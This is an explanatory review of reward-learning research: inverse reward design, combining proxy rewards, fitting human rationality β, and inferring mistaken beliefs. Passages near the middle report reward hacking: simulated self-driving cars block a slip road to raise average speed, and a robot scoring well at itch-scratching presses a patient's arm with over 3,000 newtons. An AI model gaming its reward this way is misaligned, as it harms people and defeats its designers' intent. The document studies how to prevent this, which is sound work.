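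Both papers recommend that the agent keep learning about the reward after deployment, for example by questioning the designer. The designer can also provide more evidence beforehand by writing a separate proxy for each of several environments, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposed.

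## Combining rewards written for several environments

Designers usually look for a single reward function that works across a set of training environments. This can take many rounds, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often makes it worse in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan propose *independent reward design*, in which the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each environment and ignores how it would do anywhere else. The robot then infers one true reward from all the proxies.

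### Multiplying the evidence

IRD already supplies the probability that a designer with true reward θ writes a particular proxy for a particular environment. To combine several proxies, Ratner and colleagues assume that they are *conditionally independent* given θ. When Alice writes the proxy for one map, she draws only on that map and on what she wants, and whatever she wrote for the other maps has no influence. The probabilities then multiply:

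P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(proxy 1 | θ, map 1) × … × P(proxy N | θ, map N)

In the earlier example with two routes, reaching the target adds 10 to the total reward and each square crossed subtracts 1. Suppose the robot doesn't know g, the extra penalty for each square of grass. On the original map (map A), the total reward is 5 for the dirt route and 7 − 3g for the grass shortcut, so dirt is better if g is above 2/3. Map B has the same grass shortcut, but its dirt route is eight squares long and has a total reward of only 2, so grass is better if g is below 5/3.

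Alice writes a grass penalty of 2 for map A and no grass penalty for map B. Each proxy produces the behaviour she wants on its own map but would send the robot the wrong way on the other. The proxies contradict each other if the robot takes them literally, but it can treat both as evidence about g, because any g between 2/3 and 5/3 explains both. The table gives the robot's beliefs, assuming that it starts with equal odds on three values of g, that Alice could have written any of those three values as the penalty on either map, and that β is 3.

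| True grass penalty | After map A's proxy alone | After map B's proxy alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% | 48% | under 1% |
| 1 | 49% | 48% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 8% |

Either proxy alone leaves two values about equally likely. Together they give a 91 per cent probability to a penalty that Alice never wrote. Averaging 2 and 0 would have given the same answer here by luck. If Alice had written a penalty of 6 on map A, it would have produced the same behaviour there as a penalty of 2, so IRD would have given the same result. The average, however, would have risen to 3 and sent the robot the wrong way on map B.

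### What happened when people tried it

Ratner and colleagues ran their first study with 30 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The participants used sliders to set the weights of five terrains on five grid maps, once for each map separately and once for all five together. The researchers showed them the route that a hidden true reward produced and asked them to reproduce it, so that there was a right answer to compare against. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward lost, on 100 new random maps. In a second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table.

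Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. The comparison could be unfair, since only the separate rewards benefited from Bayesian inference. The researchers therefore also applied IRD to the single reward, as if the designer had chosen it separately for each map. This reduced its regret in the grid study, but separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies, so writing them separately helps even when both methods use Bayesian inference.

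The advantage of separate proxies depends on the number of maps and how many terrains each contains. In three follow-up studies with 80 people each, separate proxies reduced time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent on average. They helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains per map, the trade-offs were trivial under either method, and with all five, the designer had to consider every terrain at once even on a single map. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though regret was lower in all four cases.

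Some maps were hard because few reward functions produced the desired route. People took longer on them, but regret on new maps was lower, since a map that rules out most rewards gives more information about the true one. The two methods led to similar regret on these hard maps. Separate proxies helped most on the easy maps, which give the robot the least information about the true reward.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

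Plain IRD learns only which behaviour Alice thinks is best on each map, however many maps she works through. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to learn how she ranks the other behaviours too. In their method, active inverse reward design, Alice chooses the best reward for the training environment from a small set of candidates, called a *query*. In the flight example, where Alice forgot to penalise overnight flights, the query contains two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, the $7 nonstop, but choosing the reward that books the $8 flight shows that she dislikes overnight flights.

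Comparing proxies in pairs can reveal much more about the designer's preferences than plain IRD. With ten candidate proxies and a designer who never errs, plain IRD can identify only the best one, while pairwise comparisons can recover the whole ranking from about 3.6 million possible orders.

Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of query. A *discrete query* is a short list of complete reward functions. A *feature query* fixes most of the weights and leaves Alice to set the rest, perhaps with sliders that show how the behaviour changes. Feature queries are useful when two complete rewards differ in so many ways that she would struggle to say which is better.

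The program picks the query with the highest expected information gain about the true reward r:

gain = H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about Alice's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known, which comes from her own inconsistency. Suppose two true rewards are equally likely, and Alice would choose a different option under each. Her answer gives one bit of information about the true reward if she never errs, and about 0.53 bits if she errs one time in ten. If the options look equally good to her whichever reward is true, her answer is just as hard to predict but gives no information about the reward.

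Checking every possible query would take too long, so the program builds one by repeatedly adding the candidate reward that raises the gain most. In tests, this did as well as searching 10,000 random queries. The method also takes little compute, because the program can work out the behaviour under each candidate in advance, and IRD's hard-to-compute normalising constant now covers only the few rewards in the query.

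The researchers tested the method on a flight-booking task with 100 flights and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A simulated designer answered 20 queries, and the program then acted in 100 unseen environments. Large queries were more informative at first, but even small random ones led to lower regret than plain IRD after as few as five answers. Actively chosen queries did better still and often recovered the true reward completely. Feature queries worked with a single adjustable weight. They also worked when the true reward depended on products of features and the designer could write only weighted sums, because the inference depends on the behaviour a reward produces, not on its form. When the inference was based on the wrong assumption that the true reward was also a weighted sum, uncertainty fell but the program still performed badly.

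These results are weak evidence about real designers, because the simulated designer chose her answers using the same formula, with the same β, that the program used to interpret them. The user studies of independent reward design are better evidence, although they tested a different task.

### Features that no environment contains

Neither method can learn about something that is absent from every training environment. If none of the maps contains lava, adding more such maps leaves the robot just as unsure about it. A similar problem arises when two features always occur together in the same proportion, because the proxies can then determine only their combined weight.

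Adding environments helps only if they differ in ways that reveal more about the true reward, and a designer may not know which environments will do that. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the system choose them. After the designer writes each proxy reward, the system updates its probability distribution over the true reward and proposes the environment expected to be most informative. The designer then writes a reward for that environment. This method combines independent reward design with the selection rule of active IRD.

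The method for choosing environments was tested on a simulated car merging into another lane. With simulated designers, the environments it chose reduced regret more than random or crowded ones did. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward led to a crash. Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds, and the method's choices led to the fewest collisions, departures from the road and other violations in held-out environments. The experts also objected to near misses that broke none of the rules, which a search for rule violations alone would have overlooked.

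If an expert thinks of a new feature midway, the system adds a weight for it and reinterprets all the earlier proxy rewards. But the system can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so a person must still add hazards such as lava to the simulator. He and Dragan warn that the method may fail if the environments where the robot is eventually used differ drastically from those available during development.

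Another option is to keep asking questions after the robot is deployed. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collected new environments in batches and posed each active IRD query in every environment of a batch. In simulations on 12-by-12 grids, queries about a single environment came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. With batches, 10 to 30 answers were enough, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features. The designer had to answer separately for each environment. When Liampas tried a single answer for the whole batch, the program never converged on a reward, because a candidate reward can be the best in one environment and the worst in another.

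### Errors that the designer repeats

Multiplying the likelihoods averages out mistakes that vary from map to map. Alice may make the grass penalty too high on one map and too low on the next, as in the example. But a designer who habitually rewards a step towards a goal, as Van Roy describes, will do so on every map, and then the proxies are not conditionally independent. Suppose each of five proxies is five times as likely under a wrong reward as under the true one. Multiplying these gives the robot odds of 3,125 to 1 for the wrong reward. If one misconception caused all five, the evidence supports odds of only about 5 to 1, yet a sixth map with the same mistake will make the robot even more confident in the wrong reward.

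The user studies could not detect this problem, because the participants saw the right route before they started. A real designer has to decide what good behaviour is and may get it wrong in the same way in every environment. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives some reason to expect this. It covers eight publications whose reward designers explained their method, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. That procedure leaves in place any fault that the designer's tests don't expose, and the same tests will miss it each time. However, the survey doesn't measure how often one designer repeats an error, which greatly affects how far the multiplied odds can be trusted.

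Errors can also produce evidence that no single reward explains. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Every candidate reward fits either what she says or what she does very badly. If one candidate gives the two observations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and another gives 0.5 and 0.0001, a learner that trusts both sources favours the first by ten to one, although neither explains the evidence well.

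Their remedy is to increase uncertainty about the reward. The method generates demonstrations, some following one input reward and the rest following the other, and infers a reward from the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a spread of rewards that produce behaviour between the two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, in the training environment, following any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs. This offers no protection if both inputs lead to the same bad behaviour, because every reward in the spread then leads to it too. A wider spread, which takes each feature's weight from either input, is more likely to contain the true reward, which a robot needs in a new environment, but it gives the robot less guidance about what to do now.

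### Larger systems

All these methods have to predict the behaviour that each candidate reward would produce, which is quick on a small grid. He and Dragan had to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward in every proposed environment, and they considered it intractable to use reinforcement learning for each one. Training a single version of GT Sophy, a program that beats top human players of the racing video game Gran Turismo, takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

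Recent projects on larger systems still judge rewards by the behaviour they produce, but have dropped IRD's probability distribution over true rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate rewards and trained a driver on each of the most promising ones. A second model compared the drives in pairs, and a person commented on the winner before the next round. The system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy. Like active IRD, it keeps the comparisons, and it uses them to reject new candidates that would rank the old drives differently. But Ma and colleagues do not choose comparisons by how informative they would be, and they used one car on one track, so their work does not test combining rewards from several environments.

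Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also start from a written proxy. Their simulators cover pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic, and their proxies fail even in the environment they were written for. A reward for high average speed teaches self-driving cars to block the slip road so that other cars cannot join. IRD would treat the blocked road as evidence of what the designer wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead collect preferences between the behaviour the proxy produces and that of a reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the proxy. With simulated preferences, this matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch. If designers can recognise bad behaviour when they see it, asking them about it is safer than assuming that the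 proxy avoids it.

The people or scores used to judge the behaviour can also miss faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which AI models write rewards, train robots on them and revise the best. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. More rounds of selection by the same score would not have exposed this fault.

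## Fitting one number: how reliably a person chooses

Inverse reward design and the methods built on it need a value for β, the designer's reliability, which their inventors assumed. Most learning from human comparisons makes a similar assumption, because the usual model leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward, so measuring β requires a known reward. This is the simplest use of known-reward tasks. Researchers fit a model of the person on those tasks, then freeze the model and use it to infer unknown rewards.

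### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter shows a person two boxes, one holding a coin and one empty, and hurries them so that they make mistakes. They take the coin in 73 of 100 tries. For two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in reward. It follows that β times the gap equals the log-odds of choosing the better option, here ln(73/27), or about 1. The gap is one coin, so β is about 1.

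The experimenter now offers the person a loaf or a book, without knowing what either is worth to them. The person is in the same hurry as before and takes the loaf 88 per cent of the time, so the log-odds are about 2. A learner with the correct β of 1 infers that the loaf is worth about 2 coins more to the person than the book. A learner that wrongly sets β to 5 infers a gap of only 0.4 coins. Both learners infer that the person prefers the loaf, but if the loaf costs one coin more than the book, the first learner buys the loaf and the second buys the book.

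With little evidence, a wrong β also distorts the learner's confidence. Suppose the learner knows that one of the two items is worth a coin more than the other but has no idea which. After seeing the person take the loaf once, it should be 73 per cent sure that the loaf is better. With β at 5, it is 99.3 per cent sure. If the person takes the loaf in three of five choices, the odds that the loaf is better should be 2.7 to 1, but with β at 5 they are 148 to 1. The person will choose the worse item at least three times out of five about one time in eight.

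The known task has to be hard enough that the person makes some mistakes. If they take the coin every time, the best-fitting β is infinite, and we can conclude only that β is high. More tries also make the estimate more precise. The standard error of β is about 0.5 with 20 tries at the boxes and about 0.2 with 100.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the method to dividing resources among people whose costs are unknown. A planner first estimates each person's costs multiplied by their β, then offers the person two identical allocations with different payments. The costs of the two allocations cancel out, so the choice depends only on β and the known difference in payment. This lets the planner estimate β and divide the earlier estimates by it to recover the costs. The bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to 1/β, so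 the method works poorly for someone who chooses almost at random.

### A separate coefficient for each kind of feedback

A person may be clumsy at steering a robot but good at judging which of two routes is better. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues therefore fitted a separate β for each of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person chooses | What β multiplies |
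|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An action at each step | The value of that action, including later rewards |
| Comparison | One of two complete routes | The total reward of the route |
| Emergency stop | When to halt a robot on its planned route | The reward collected up to that moment |

In each case, the researchers told the person which reward to pursue, collected feedback, and took the β that made this feedback most probable. For comparisons and stops, this is the β that maximises the sum, over all the feedback, of

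β r(c) − log Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the known reward of the chosen option, and c′ runs over every option the person could have chosen. The same formula applies to demonstrations, one action at a time.

The main experiments used a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours and an exit in one corner. A reward function gave each colour a number. Ghosal and colleagues considered 1,000 candidate reward functions and fixed the overall size of the numbers so that the learner could distinguish a large reward from a high β. For each kind of feedback, a simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, which the learner used to fit β, and then five on an unknown reward. The researchers scaled regret so that 0 means doing as well as if the true reward were known and 1 means doing no better than moving at random. They also measured reward error, the squared distance between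 the inferred and true numbers.

When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. The learner that fitted β had about as little regret as one given the true β. A learner that assumed β was 1 did much worse with people whose choices were very noisy.

### People with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who were not Boltzmann-rational. They took the biases from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), which models each bias by altering part of an otherwise competent planner. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, "extremal" people cared about the most intense moment of a route instead of its total reward, and optimists overrated the chance of good outcomes. All also made random errors.

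With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopic and extremal people but not for optimists. For people who were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so fitting probably helped, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 could be chance. Fitting also helped when myopic people gave comparisons, but made little difference when they used emergency stops.

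A fitted β can help even though the model is wrong. A biased person often passes up reward on the known tasks, which counts as unreliability in the model, so the fitted β is low and the learner draws weaker conclusions from the person's behaviour. Much of the benefit seems to come from these weaker conclusions. When the researchers lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic people, the fitted learner's advantage over the default learner shrank, and when they raised it to 5, the advantage grew.

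The method works only if the best-fitting β is also similar for the known and unknown rewards. Ghosal and colleagues checked this by computing the best β for every candidate reward. It barely changed for myopic people but varied more for optimists, so an optimist's β measured on one reward could be wrong for another.

A stable β and a close fit do not guarantee accurate reward inference. Both held for extremely myopic people, yet the fitted learner still did worse than one that knew about the myopia. Nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well under the Boltzmann model, so the learner could not identify the true one.

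### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes a choice that is worse than the best option by some amount, which we can call the loss, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × loss)

For a slip that reduces the reward by 2, this limit is 0.14 when β is 1 and 0.00005 when β is 5. A learner that overestimates β therefore treats an ordinary slip as nearly impossible under the true reward and moves its belief to another reward that makes the slip look sensible. With only five pieces of feedback, it may not see enough good choices to recover.

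A learner that underestimates β gives good choices too little weight. It stays uncertain for longer, but the average of its candidate rewards may still lead to the right route. In the simulations, underestimating β hardly affected regret but increased reward error. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation is that rewards with quite different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. The error matters if a robot later has to weigh the inferred reward against a known cost, like the price of the loaf.

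The paper also claims that if the person never errs, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With the denominator included, the best-fitting candidates are those that rate the chosen option furthest above the alternatives, and the true reward may not be one of them. Underestimating β can therefore still mislead the learner, though it is safer than overestimating it.

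Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different algorithm in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality β, from random to optimal, and interpreted each demonstrator's behavior using each of the four β values. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when β was set below its true value. Overall, slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it.

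### The study with real participants

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Every participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions on the grid. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth, and reaching the exit earned another 250. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route took on each colour.

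The researchers fitted β on four of a participant's five reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, leaving out each function in turn, for 35 trials in all. Compared with setting β to 1, fitting improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants were already close to optimal. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

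These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and one person's trials are likely to resemble each other. The baseline of β = 1 is also arbitrary, because β depends on the units of reward. Counting the same payments in cents instead of dollars divides β by 100. Still, the study shows that a β measured on real people can carry over to new rewards, at least with the same grid and controls.

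### Choosing what to ask

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave more information than comparisons only when β was high, although a person giving a demonstration picks from everything they could do instead of from two options. At low β, comparisons gave more information, even if the person was equally reliable at both.

To see why, imagine a bakery with 20 items. A customer values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. The learner knows only that the favourite is one of four loaves, each equally likely. It can let the customer order from the whole shop, as in a demonstration, or ask them to choose between two of the loaves.

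| Customer's β | Information from an open order | Information from comparing two loaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

An unreliable customer usually orders one of the 16 irrelevant items, which reveals nothing about the loaves. The comparison excludes those items. A reliable customer usually orders the favourite, which half of all comparisons would leave out.

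A learner that chooses its own questions therefore uses β twice, to pick the question and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested these uses separately by giving the learner the correct β for one, both or neither, and a default value otherwise. In one simulation, people were very poor at demonstrations (β of 0.1) and very good at comparisons (β of 10), and the default was 1 for every kind of feedback. The correct β mattered most for picking the question. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, and the default of 10 was too high for every kind. The learner mostly asked for demonstrations even with the default, so the correct β mattered more for interpreting them. These results are evidence against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons.

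### Mistakes that always go the same way

A single β can represent how often a person errs, but not the direction of the errors. Suppose the person with the two boxes always takes the one on the left, rather than making hurried mistakes, and the coin was there in 73 of the 100 tries. The fitted β is still about 1. If the experimenter then puts the loaf on the left and the book on the right, the person takes the loaf ten times out of ten. A learner that uses this β to compare a one-coin preference for the loaf with a one-coin preference for the book will calculate odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the loaf, although the choices contain no evidence about either item. All 27 mistakes in the known tasks were on the left, which was evidence of the habit, but β doesn't record which side the mistakes were on.

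Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior.

Real people repeat their mistakes too. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. They also tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game with a known objective. On all three kitchen layouts, it predicted the players' actions no better than chance.

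Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy, with better policies exponentially more probable, and then stick to it. Each action is evidence about the person's habits. This model predicted the players' actions nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people. They did not test whether it also infers rewards better.

A single number can represent one kind of consistent mistake, since β is negative for someone who reliably picks the worse option. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from several experts at once and let each expert's coefficient be positive, zero or negative. Without known rewards, they can't determine the signs from the choices alone, so they have to assume that reliable experts outnumber hostile ones. A few choices from each expert with known rewards would settle that expert's sign.

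Other papers let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) gives each state its own β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own β when training language models on human preferences. A second language model estimates the probability that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the higher this probability, the closer β is to 0. In tests where three-quarters of the preferences were biased, models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than models trained with a fixed β. But the method relies on the second model to recognise a bias. Also, because β never goes below 0, the method can ignore a biased preference but cannot infer from it what the person would have chosen without the bias.

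## Learning a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world responds

Fitting β models every mistake as random, but people also make mistakes because they misjudge what their actions do. A driver who mistakes an icy road for a dry one brakes hard, which would be right on a dry road, and skids. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) model such a person as planning well based on mistaken beliefs about how the world responds. They learn the person's *believed dynamics*, meaning what the person thinks each action leads to, from behaviour on tasks with known rewards. They then use these beliefs to interpret the person's behaviour on tasks with unknown rewards.

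The planner D for this person replaces the world model's transitions with the ones the person believes in, then plans sensibly. The learner has to find only those believed transitions, which is a much smaller task than learning an unrestricted planner.

### How a false belief passes for a preference

Suppose a person uses two buttons to steer a delivery cart along the row of four squares. The red button moves the cart one square left and the green button moves it one square right, but the person believes the reverse. They can't see the cart, so they never discover their mistake. When the cart is on the doorstep and they are allowed one press, they press red 95 per cent of the time, expecting the cart to reach the pavement.

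A learner that assumes the person understands the buttons concludes that they want the cart at the bakery. With β at 1, the log-odds of about 3 imply that the bakery is worth 3 more to them than the pavement. The pavement is actually worth 3 more, so the learner infers a preference of the right size but in the wrong direction. With only two buttons, a β of −1 would describe this person just as well. But no value of β fits someone who mixes up four arrow keys and presses left to go up.

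The learner can't detect the false belief from the person's choices, because some reward function reproduces those choices under the real dynamics. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows how a learner can arrive at such a reward function, which mixes the person's goals with their beliefs. A robot that maximises it repeats the person's mistake. The size of the error in the inferred reward depends on how wrong the belief is and on the environment. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often they would veer off course on a grid. As the underestimate grew, the reward error rose faster on some grids than on others.

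Real people's feedback also depends on what they believe about the dynamics. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, asked 211 people to help plan a cartoon elf's route to a cookie without letting it fall into a hole. They told a random subset that the ground was stable and the rest that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk. Participants chose between routes, dragged routes into a new shape, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to replan.

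Hearing that the ground was slippery shifted participants' feedback by roughly one standard deviation towards routes that suit slippery ground. Their own ratings of how likely the elf was to slip accounted for between a third and just over half of this shift. Some of the rest may have come from participants doing what they thought the instructions called for. The pattern did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so switching kinds would probably not remove the problem. However, the two descriptions of the ground were starkly different, so everyday misconceptions may have smaller effects.

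### Inverse soft Q-learning

A learner can usually find out how a world works by recording what follows each action. This doesn't reveal beliefs, because the record shows where the cart went and not where the person expected it to go. Reddy and colleagues work backwards from the person's choices instead, with an algorithm they call *inverse soft Q-learning*. It assumes that the person's policy, π, follows the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. The values Q obey the *soft Bellman equation*, which ties the value of an action to what the person expects to follow from it:

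Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. R is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor on later rewards, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. The sum in V runs over the available actions. The equation is "soft" because V is a smoothed version of the highest available Q-value. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0, V is about 2.1, and if both have a Q-value of 2, V is about 2.7.

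Someone who knew the person's beliefs and rewards could calculate Q and predict the behaviour. In the known-reward tasks, the learner has the rewards and the behaviour, and needs the beliefs. It keeps a separate set of Q-values for each task, because the rewards differ, but a single T for all of them, because what the person thinks a button does shouldn't depend on where the reward is. It then adjusts T and all the Q-values together to make this cost as small as possible:

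cost = −Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ / 2) × Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum covers every action the person took in every task i, and it is small when the Q-values make those actions probable. The second sum penalises δᵢ(s, a), the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ sets how heavily. This penalty pushes T to be consistent with the Q-values that explain the behaviour. Without it, the Q-values could fit the behaviour perfectly while T remained arbitrary.

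In the cart example, suppose an experimenter puts three coins on the bakery and the person presses green 95 per cent of the time. This implies that Q is about 3 higher for green than for red. The gaps can then be close to zero only if the person believes that green leads to the bakery and red does not.

Reddy and colleagues present the soft Bellman equation as a constraint, but one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers noted that the penalty makes it a second objective. The algorithm can violate the equation to some extent if doing so fits the behaviour better. The penalty's weight, ρ, was 0.002 in the grid experiments and in a video game, and 2 in a task with continuous movement.

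Continuous movement also means there are infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks the equation only in a sample of them, gathered by acting at random in the real world. To avoid averaging over infinitely many possible next states, it assumes that the person expects a single definite outcome from each action. But people do seem to take uncertainty into account, as another reviewer objected.

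Earlier methods handled narrower cases. In 2013, Matthew Golub and colleagues inferred how rhesus monkeys expected a brain–computer interface to respond, but their method assumed simple linear dynamics. Anna Rafferty and colleagues identified students' misconceptions in educational games by choosing from a fixed list of candidates.

### Why one known task is not enough

Different beliefs can explain the same behaviour, much as different rewards can. With only one known task, the learner could suppose that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. In the cart example, the person would think both buttons send the cart to the bakery. Pressing green would then be as good as any other choice, so this belief would explain anything the person did.

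If the experimenter moves the coins to the pavement, the person switches to red. Someone who thought that both buttons led to the bakery would expect no coins from either, so they would have no reason to prefer red. The learner could explain the second choice by supposing that the person thinks both buttons lead to the pavement, but the same beliefs have to explain both tasks, and these would not explain the first.

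The table shows the behaviour that each of four possible beliefs predicts, with β = 1 and three coins at stake. The person's actual figure is 95 per cent in both tasks.

| What the person believes | Presses green when the coins are on the bakery | Presses red when the coins are on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Red goes left, green goes right (true) | 5% | 5% |
| Red goes right, green goes left | 95% | 95% |
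| Both buttons go left | 50% | 50% |
| Green goes left, red does nothing | 95% | 50% |

The Boltzmann formula already counts against the belief that both buttons go left, since a person who held it would press them equally often. But the belief that green goes left and red does nothing fits the first task perfectly, and only the second task rules it out.

A second remedy is to restrict what the person can believe. Reddy and colleagues allow only outcomes that some action could really produce from the current state:

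T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a means to take action b. In this version, the person understands what can happen next but confuses which action causes it. From the doorstep, the cart can only reach the bakery or the pavement, so the person can't believe that red does nothing. The first task alone therefore shows that they have the buttons swapped. The learner can also translate each observed action into the intended one and pass the result to an ordinary IRL method.

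The restriction suits mix-ups between controls, but it excludes some common errors. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia and may expect a moving object to stop as soon as they let go of the controls. If no real action stops the object that quickly, the restricted model can't represent this belief.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about how much an agent's behaviour across many goals reveals. They consider agents that reliably achieve goals made of up to n successive sub-goals. Such an agent's success rate is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. By asking the agent to choose between pairs of goals, an observer can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

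√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition happens half the time, its probability can be estimated to within 0.1 from the behavior of an agent that does at least half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, though the estimate is less accurate for them.

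The theorem recovers the real dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, so it doesn't cover a person who keeps sending the cart the wrong way. It does support the case for varied tasks. Richens and colleagues also prove that a perfect agent whose goals all lie one step ahead reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, because its choices show which action is likelier to work but not how likely. The one-press cart tasks avoid this problem only because the Boltzmann formula lets the learner infer the size of a difference from how often the person slips.

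### Tests on simulated people

Reddy and colleagues first tested whether the algorithm could recover beliefs they had built into simulated people. One test used a grid of 49 squares, with one possible task for each target square. One simulated person mixed up the four direction keys in the same way everywhere. Another mixed them up differently depending on the square, so that the same key might seem to lead down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half.

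The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The more tasks it trained on, the more accurately it predicted where the simulated person expected to go. Beliefs were much easier to learn when the scrambling was the same everywhere. Restricting beliefs to reachable outcomes also helped in that case, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from square to square.

In the continuous task, a simulated person used arrow keys to steer a point to a target. The keys controlled acceleration, but the person acted as if they controlled velocity and there were no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. After training on 49 targets, the algorithm correctly inferred both misconceptions. It represented the person's beliefs with eight numbers and estimated the two for inertia as 0, although their value in the actual task was 1.

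Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference with learned beliefs only in simulation. They returned to the grid with uniformly scrambled keys, learned the person's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, and then ran a standard IRL method on behaviour with an unknown reward, inferring a separate reward for each square. To score the result, they trained a policy on the inferred reward and measured how much true reward it collected, over ten tasks with ten random runs each. The IRL method recovered the reward accurately when it used the learned beliefs, but failed under the assumption that the person knew the real dynamics.

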